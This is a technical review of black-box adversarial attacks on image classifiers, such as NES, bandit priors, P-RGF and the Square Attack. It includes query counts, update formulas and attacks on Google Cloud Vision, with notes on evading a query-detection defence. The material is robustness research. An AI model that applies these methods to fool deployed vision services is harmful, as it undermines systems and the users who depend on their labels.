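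Ilyas and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack as concurrent work and similar to their own two-step algorithm. Both start from an image of the target class and move towards the original image while keeping the target label. The Boundary Attack acts on a yes-or-no answer after each proposal, while their proxy-score attack collects 2,500 answers before each move. The Boundary Attack also minimises the Euclidean length of the change and has no fixed bound per pixel.

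Brendel and colleagues report that untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network took about 1.2 million queries to converge, averaged over 20 images. An attacker can stop much earlier. In their targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the network labelled a picture "dalmatian" that was clearly a cat to a person. They also attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognizes brand names and one that recognizes celebrities. Some of the changes to the images were as small as those needed for ImageNet networks, but most were larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

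*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) compared the Boundary Attack with the label-only NES attack on Inception-v3, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images and target labels. Within 15,000 queries, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of images and the NES attack on none. The NES attack needed at least 276,000 queries to succeed, with a median of 2.48 million, close to the published 2.7 million. Brunner and colleagues' own version of the Boundary Attack, which favours smooth patterns and other promising directions, reached 85% with a median of 5,432 queries, less than half the number NES needed when given every probability.

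The test somewhat favoured the Boundary Attack. Brunner and colleagues counted any change with a Euclidean length below 25.89 as a success. Every change within 0.05 per value meets that limit, but so can a change that alters some values far more. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured the largest change to any value in targeted ImageNet attacks. After 20,000 queries, the median was still 0.326 for the Boundary Attack, compared with 0.091 for HopSkipJumpAttack. The Boundary Attack's lead under an l-infinity bound is therefore less certain. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJumpAttack for both measures and found it more efficient than the proxy-score attack as well.

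### Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service used several thousand labels that Google had not listed publicly, and it returned at most ten of them, with scores whose meaning was unclear.

The algorithm doesn't need most of the missing information. The attacker needs only one target label, and can get "dog" by submitting a photograph of a dog. The meaning of the scores hardly matters either, because NES uses only differences between scores, and any smooth rescaling that keeps their order leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged. If the list shortens and drops "dog", the attacker can back off, as with any other loss of the label.

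The attack turned the dog photograph into a picture that looks like the skiers. The perturbation bound was 0.1, about 25 brightness steps and twice the bound in the ImageNet tests. Google's service labelled the resulting picture "dog" with a score of 91% and "dog like mammal" with 87%. The labels "skiing" and "ski" disappeared, but "snow" remained at 84% and "arctic" at 70%. The scores do not have to sum to one, so the score for "dog" could rise without lowering the score for "snow".

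The preprint also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle, which the service had labelled "weapon" and "firearm", among other things. Here the relevant scores were visible from the start, so the attacker could begin at the original picture. Ilyas and colleagues minimised the highest score of any label similar in meaning to "gun":

$$F^*(x) = \max_{\text{label} \sim \text{"gun"}} \text{score}(\text{label}\,|\,x).$$

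Under this objective, the attack can't succeed just by swapping one word for a near-synonym. With a bound of 0.1, the original class disappeared from the results.

These two pictures prove that such attacks were possible, including a targeted one on a commercial classifier that hid most of its scores, but neither paper gives a success rate or a query count for Google's service. Readers could check the result by downloading the images from *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post by the researchers' group, LabSix, and trying them in Google's public demo.

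Cost also limited later tests. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) report in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images. On Google's service, they compared their attack with only one other, because some alternatives might have cost $150 for each picture attacked.

Brunner and colleagues used only the labels and needed far fewer queries. After 346 queries, Google's service labelled a photograph of a person "bear", and none of the remaining labels hinted at a person. In another picture, they removed the pedestrians from the labels after 1,000 queries. The changes were visible, but they judged them small enough to fool an unsuspecting viewer. These are also single examples. *PuriDefense* (2024) gives another, in which a Boundary Attack limited to 2,500 queries found an almost imperceptible change.

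Success rates on larger samples come mostly from attacks that use other networks to craft the altered image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that an untargeted attack using 20 such networks changed Google's top label for 91% of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries and pixel changes of at most 12 brightness steps. Any new top label counted as a success, even a near-synonym, so this goal is much easier than getting a photo of skiers labeled as a dog.

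Targeted attacks of this kind work much better than in 2016, when 18% of Liu and colleagues' examples received a label close to the target from Clarifai. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that Google's service returned the target label, or one with a similar meaning, for 57% of pictures built on one network and 70% of those built on several. *S$^4$ST* (2024) reports averages of 69.6% and 91.7% across the services of Google, Microsoft and Baidu, for 100 images with five targets each. The target only had to appear somewhere in the returned list. The attacker can build these pictures without feedback from the service, so hiding the scores does not defend against them.

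Label-only attacks now need fewer queries too. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present an untargeted attack designed to work with as few as 100 queries. They report that it outperforms earlier label-only attacks, including on commercial services, and that Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries, never detected it.

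### How well the algorithm uses the score

The partial-information algorithm had almost no direct competitors for years. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found no other originally designed for a classifier that returns only the top $k$ scores, even though they consider this the most likely situation for an attack on a commercial service. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) has "top-K" in its full title, but it assumes that the attacker sees all probabilities, and $K$ is the number of top labels the attacker wants to replace.

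Suya and colleagues therefore adapted the Square Attack, a random search that normally needs the full list of scores, to compete with the NES attack. They started it from a picture of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. Both attacks were targeted and had up to 100,000 queries per image, with only the top label's score visible. The adapted Square Attack beat the NES attack by a clear margin as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only labels, mostly beat both.

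An attacker who can see a score can ignore it and run a label-only attack such as SignFlip, so access to the score cannot make an attack harder. If an attack that uses the score does worse, it is using its queries inefficiently. The NES estimate is part of the problem, since replacing it with random search helped. The starting point is probably not a cause, because label-only attacks usually also begin from an image of the target class.

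Another part may be deciding when to shrink the box. The NES version shrinks it once the loss on the target label falls below a fixed threshold. When Suya and colleagues used that rule with the Square Attack, the attack did even worse, and they had to replace the fixed threshold with one that halves after ten failures in a row. An attacker has to balance a higher score against a smaller change, and neither rule seems to do this well.

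One early algorithm needed 49,624 queries, but a service that returns a single score should not count on attackers needing that many. Suya and colleagues report that at 10,000 queries, the best attacks with full scores succeed almost every time, while the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time. They expect an attack that makes proper use of the top $k$ scores to do significantly better than 20%.

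## Using what is already known about the gradient

The optimality argument for NES assumes that the gradient could be any vector. *Prior Convictions* drops this assumption. An attacker who has already taken some steps and knows that the input is a photograph can predict part of the gradient before sending another query. Ilyas and colleagues measured two such gradient priors and built an attack that uses them.

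### Evidence for the two priors

The time prior is the similarity between gradients at successive steps of an attack. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images and found that the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The gradients stayed correlated even when a single step had a Euclidean length of 4, a typical limit for the total change to an image in an l2 attack. An attacker who discards old estimates after each step therefore loses information that is still mostly valid. A single new NES estimate replaces little of it, because its cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about 0.01.

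The data prior is the similarity between gradient values at neighbouring pixels. To measure it, Ilyas and colleagues cut the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles and replaced every value with the average of its tile in the same colour channel. The averaged gradients still pointed in fairly similar directions to the originals, even with large tiles.

With tiles six pixels wide, 36 values share one number, and the attacker has about 7,450 numbers to estimate instead of 268,203. Let $c$ be the cosine between the tiled gradient and the original. An estimate from $k$ random tiled directions then has an expected squared cosine with the true gradient of

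$$c^2 \cdot \frac{k}{7{,}450}, \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{k}{268{,}203}$$

without tiles. Tiling multiplies the cosine by about $6c$, so it helps whenever $c$ is above one sixth. If neighbouring gradient values were unrelated, $c$ would be about one sixth and the attacker would gain nothing.

ZOO had already searched on coarse grids for the same reason. But a search confined to such a subspace can't converge to the true optimum, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper on convergence. An attacker can usually accept that, because the attack ends as soon as the model outputs a wrong label.

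### The bandit algorithm

In each round of bandit optimisation, a player chooses an action and learns the loss for that action only. The loss function can change between rounds, and the player's choices are usually judged against the best single action in hindsight. The player therefore needs a running record of what it learned in earlier rounds. Ilyas and colleagues treat the gradient estimate as the action, and its negative inner product with the true gradient as the loss. The running record is a latent vector $v$, which also serves as the gradient estimate.

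Each round of the attack has three parts:

1. Move the image by one PGD step, with $v$ in place of the gradient.
2. Draw a random direction $u$ with a length of about 1, and query the classifier at two mirrored points, $x + \rho(v + \delta u)$ and $x + \rho(v - \delta u)$.
3. Compute a correction from the two losses and use it to update $v$:

$$\Delta = \frac{L(x + \rho(v+\delta u)) - L(x + \rho(v-\delta u))}{\rho\,\delta}\,u.$$

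(The published pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order and then adds the result to $v$, which would make the classifier more confident in the correct label. The formula above has the sign that the attack needs.)

The attacker uses the time prior by keeping $v$ from one round to the next. For the data prior, $v$ and $u$ each hold one number per tile and colour, and the attacker enlarges them to full size before changing the picture.

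Under an l2 bound the update is simple addition, $v \leftarrow v + \eta\Delta$. Under an l-infinity bound, every entry of $v$ must stay between $-1$ and $1$, and the attack uses a rule called exponentiated gradients. It converts each entry to a number between 0 and 1, $p = (v+1)/2$, and updates it by

$$p \leftarrow \frac{p\,e^{\eta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\eta\Delta} + (1-p)\,e^{-\eta\Delta}}, \qquad v = 2p - 1.$$

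Starting from $v = 0$, repeated updates give $v = \tanh(\eta\sum\Delta)$ for each entry, so the rule compresses a running total into the permitted range. The hyperbolic tangent keeps the sign of its input, and the image step uses only signs, so the more elaborate rule can affect the attack only by changing which points the attacker queries.

To first order, $v$ also cancels in the difference between the two losses, so $\Delta \approx 2\langle\nabla L, u\rangle u$, which is twice an NES estimate from a single direction. The bandit attack is therefore close to NES with a running total of the estimates. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) compares the time prior to momentum.

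In practice, the two attacks differ in how often they take a step. In the tests that follow, NES used 100 queries per step under the l-infinity bound and 10 under the l2 bound, and started a new gradient estimate after each step. The bandit attack takes a step after every two queries and carries its running estimate forward. With 10,000 queries under the l-infinity bound, NES can take 100 steps and the bandit attack can take 5,000. Ilyas and colleagues prove no guarantee for the bandit attack, so the evidence for it is experimental.

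### The untargeted test on Inception-v3

Ilyas and colleagues attacked 10,000 random ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries each, and chose the settings for every attack by grid search. Bandits-T uses only the time prior, and Bandits-TD uses both the time and data priors. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures by counting each failure as 10,000 queries, and is not in the paper.

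| Bound | Attack | Failures | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries on images NES solved | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| l-infinity | Bandits-T | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| l-infinity | Bandits-TD | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |
| l2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 | 5,367 |
| l2 | Bandits-T | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 | 4,912 |
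| l2 | Bandits-TD | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 | 3,120 |

Averaging query counts only over successful attacks can make a better attack look worse. Under the l-infinity bound, Bandits-T appears to need slightly more queries than NES, 1,781 against 1,735. But Bandits-T also fooled the classifier on many images where NES failed, and those took roughly 6,000 queries each. These images raise the average for Bandits-T but are left out of the average for NES. On the images that NES solved, Bandits-T needed 1,214 queries and Bandits-TD needed 703. Even this comparison favours NES, because it leaves out every image on which NES failed.

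The time prior nearly halved the failures under the l-infinity bound but removed only about one in eight under the l2 bound. NES already moved every 10 queries under the l2 bound, which may have left less to gain from moving more often. The data prior more than halved the remaining failures under the l-infinity bound and almost halved them under l2.

The paper's text overstates some of the results in its table. It says that Bandits-TD fails six times less often than NES under the l-infinity bound and three times less often under l2, but the table gives 4.8 and 2.2. It also says that, on the images NES solved, Bandits-TD is 2.5 times as query-efficient under l-infinity and 5 times under l2, but the table gives 2.5 and 2.9. The abstract's ranges of two to four times fewer queries and two to five times fewer failures are consistent with the table.

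### Other networks and targeted attacks

The advantage was less reliable when Ilyas and colleagues reused the Inception-v3 settings on ResNet-50 and VGG16. Under the l-infinity bound, Bandits-TD still failed less often than NES, with failure rates of 3.4% against 10.4% on ResNet-50 and 8.4% against 10.5% on VGG16. Under the l2 bound, its failure rate was about the same as that of NES on ResNet-50 but higher on VGG16, at 17.2% against 11.6%. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless write that their best method "consistently outperforms NES".

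For VGG16 under l2, Bandits-TD uses a mean of 594 queries over its successes but 1,219 on the images NES solved. Given the failure rates, these figures can both be correct only if the second includes failed attempts.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, reports the same weakness in Bandits-TD, in tests on 1,000 images under a looser l2 bound. Against VGG-16, NES succeeded on 98.7% of images and Bandits-TD on 94.9%, although Bandits-TD needed far fewer queries when it did succeed. Against Inception-v3, the network its designers had tuned it for, Bandits-TD succeeded on 97.2% of images and NES on 95.5%.

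*Prior Convictions* says that the bandit attack also adapts easily to targeted attacks. Moon and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images with up to 100,000 queries each, after tuning two of the attack's step sizes. The bandit attack reached the target label on 92.3% of images with a mean of 26,421 queries, while NES reached it on 99.7% with a mean of 16,284. The evidence for the bandit attack therefore doesn't extend to targeted attacks, the task for which Ilyas and colleagues designed NES. One possible reason for the weaker result is that the running total never decays, so outdated directions may hinder a long attack.

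It is also unclear how much the bandit algorithm adds to the tiles. *Prior Convictions* reports no version of NES with the data prior. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar estimator, RGF (random gradient-free), which compares each of 50 random directions with one shared query and keeps no information between steps. With tiles, RGF succeeded on 99.1% of images on Inception-v3, 100% on VGG-16 and 99.8% on ResNet-50. If failures count as 10,000 queries, it used about 990, 460 and 540 queries per image, and Bandits-TD used about 1,130, 770 and 820. In that test, at least, an attacker could get the full benefit of Bandits-TD by using tiles and measuring slopes with fewer queries.

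### Another network's gradient as the prior

The larger contribution of *Prior Convictions* may be the idea that any advance information about the gradient can save queries. Cheng and colleagues took the prior from a surrogate, a different network whose weights the attacker has. Their attack, P-RGF, tilts each random direction towards the surrogate's gradient $v$:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,(I - vv^T)\,\xi_i,$$

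where $\xi_i$ is a random unit vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt. The best $\lambda$ depends on the cosine $\alpha$ between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ but can estimate it with a few queries. One query measures the slope along $v$, and ten more, repeated every ten steps, estimate the length of the target's gradient.

The formula for the best $\lambda$ shows that a surrogate's gradient can be useful even when it is only slightly aligned with the true gradient. With 50 queries per estimate on an Inception-v3 picture, the attacker should ignore the surrogate if the cosine $\alpha$ between the two gradients is below about 0.002. Above about 0.019 (an angle of 88.9 degrees), the attacker should use the surrogate's gradient unchanged and skip the 50 queries. Liu and colleagues had found that the gradients of different networks are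 almost at right angles, but in so many dimensions such a gradient can still be more useful than 50 queries.

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, P-RGF attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded for 98.1% of images, with a mean of 745 queries. Adding tiles raised the success rate to 99.1% and reduced the mean to 649 queries. The surrogate helped most at the start of an attack and less as the image moved away from the original. Unlike the time and data priors, the method requires the attacker to have a network trained for a similar task.

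The 2021 paper by Cheng and colleagues asks what a prior can guarantee. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along a prior direction as well as along $q$ random ones. If $D$ is the squared cosine between the prior and the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the best estimate is

$$D + \frac{q}{d-1}(1-D).$$

This is never below $q/d$, the value without a prior. A useless prior therefore adds one query per step but does not otherwise reduce the guaranteed rate of progress. The formula follows from geometry and holds for any gradient, but the convergence proofs cover only smooth convex functions, which have no separate local optima, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

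It also gives a rough value for the time prior. If the attacker uses the previous estimate as the prior, and successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9, then $D$ is about 0.81 times the squared cosine between the previous estimate and the previous gradient. The squared cosine settles at about $5.3\,q/d$, roughly what the attacker would get without a prior by measuring five times as many directions at each step.

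Larger steps make the previous estimate less useful, because the gradient changes more between them. Smaller steps make it more useful, which partly makes up for their slower progress. In targeted attacks on 500 MNIST digits, Cheng and colleagues found that halving the step size raised RGF's median from 777 queries to 1,596. With the previous estimate as a prior, the median rose only from 484 to 572. Reusing the estimate therefore also limits the extra queries needed when an attacker chooses too small a step, which is a likely mistake against an unfamiliar network.

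### Searching without a gradient

Moon and colleagues kept the data prior but did not estimate the gradient. If the loss were linear, the best change within an l-infinity bound would push every value up or down as far as the bound allows. They ran white-box PGD to convergence and found that most values ended at one of these two extremes. The attack then becomes a choice between plus and minus $\epsilon$ for each value.

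Their attack makes that choice for large blocks first. It starts with blocks 32 pixels wide on a 256-by-256 grid, which gives 192 blocks over three colours. It switches a block from minus to plus if this raises the loss, and can also switch blocks back. The attacker keeps a list of blocks sorted by their last known gain, and so can try the most promising ones first without measuring all of them again. When no switch helps, the attacker splits each block into four and continues. Most attacks end before the blocks become very small.

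Moon and colleagues reran the untargeted test on Inception-v3. The block attack succeeded on 98.5% of images with a mean of 722 queries, compared with 94.9% and 1,030 queries for the bandit attack, which used updated settings from its designers, and 80.3% and 1,660 queries for NES. At a perturbation bound of 0.01, the success rates fell to 81.3% for the block attack, 72.4% for the bandit attack and 48.2% for NES. The block attack also did best in the targeted test, with 99.9% success and 7,485 queries, less than half as many as NES. It has one main setting, the initial block size, and its results varied less than the bandit attack's when Moon and colleagues changed the settings.

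The Square Attack (2020) is simpler still. At each step the attacker adds a randomly placed square of colour to the picture and keeps it only if the loss moves in the desired direction. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) tested it on Inception-v3 with the same perturbation bound and query limit as *Prior Convictions*. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 images, with a mean of 221 queries and a median of 31. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the mean to about 260, roughly a sixth of the figure for Bandits-TD, though the two attacks were tested on different samples of images.

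Random search probably needs fewer queries than NES partly because each of its queries is also a possible move, whereas NES moves only once every 50 or 100 queries. The Square Attack also benefits from a starting pattern designed for convolutional networks. Krone and colleagues found that their attack, which trains a small network to predict which changes will work, needed a median of 79 queries on a vision transformer, against 102 for the Square Attack. It also needed fewer queries than the Square Attack on the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3.

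### Where the attacks stand in 2026

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023; latest version 2025) compares 29 query-based attacks in one codebase. Among attacks that see scores, MCG did best overall and P-RGF came close; both use surrogates. The Square Attack led the random searches, and SignHunter led the attacks that estimate gradients, a group that includes NES and the bandit attack. At the largest perturbation bound, about 0.125, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack on 100%. NES may have had poor settings in this test, since Moon and colleagues measured an 80.3% success rate for it at less than half that bound, though on a different network.

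The bandit attack remains a standard test for new defences. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues allowed only 1,000 queries per image. On an undefended ResNet-50 under an l-infinity bound of 0.05, the bandit attack succeeded on 87.05% of images and the Square Attack on 99.47%.

The Gradient Confusion Defense alters the probabilities that the classifier returns, so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one. It uses the network's derivatives to choose the alteration and never changes the top label. It cut the bandit attack's success rate on ResNet-50 to 35.65%. On a vision transformer, it cut the Square Attack's success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, although an older defence called AAA cut it further, to 26.74%.

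The defence also makes the scores less useful to honest users. The returned probabilities differed from the real ones by a total of 0.58 on average, so about 29% of the probability moved to different labels. Of the five defences for which Javeri and colleagues report this figure, theirs changed the scores most. The average angle between the false gradient and the true one was between 24.5 and 84.4 degrees for the images they examined, and an attacker who follows a gradient less than 90 degrees from the true one still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

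They also tried two versions of the Square Attack adapted to this kind of defence, which succeeded on 24% and 30% of images. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, so they are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Such an attacker could also switch to a label-only attack, which the defence doesn't affect because it never changes the top label.
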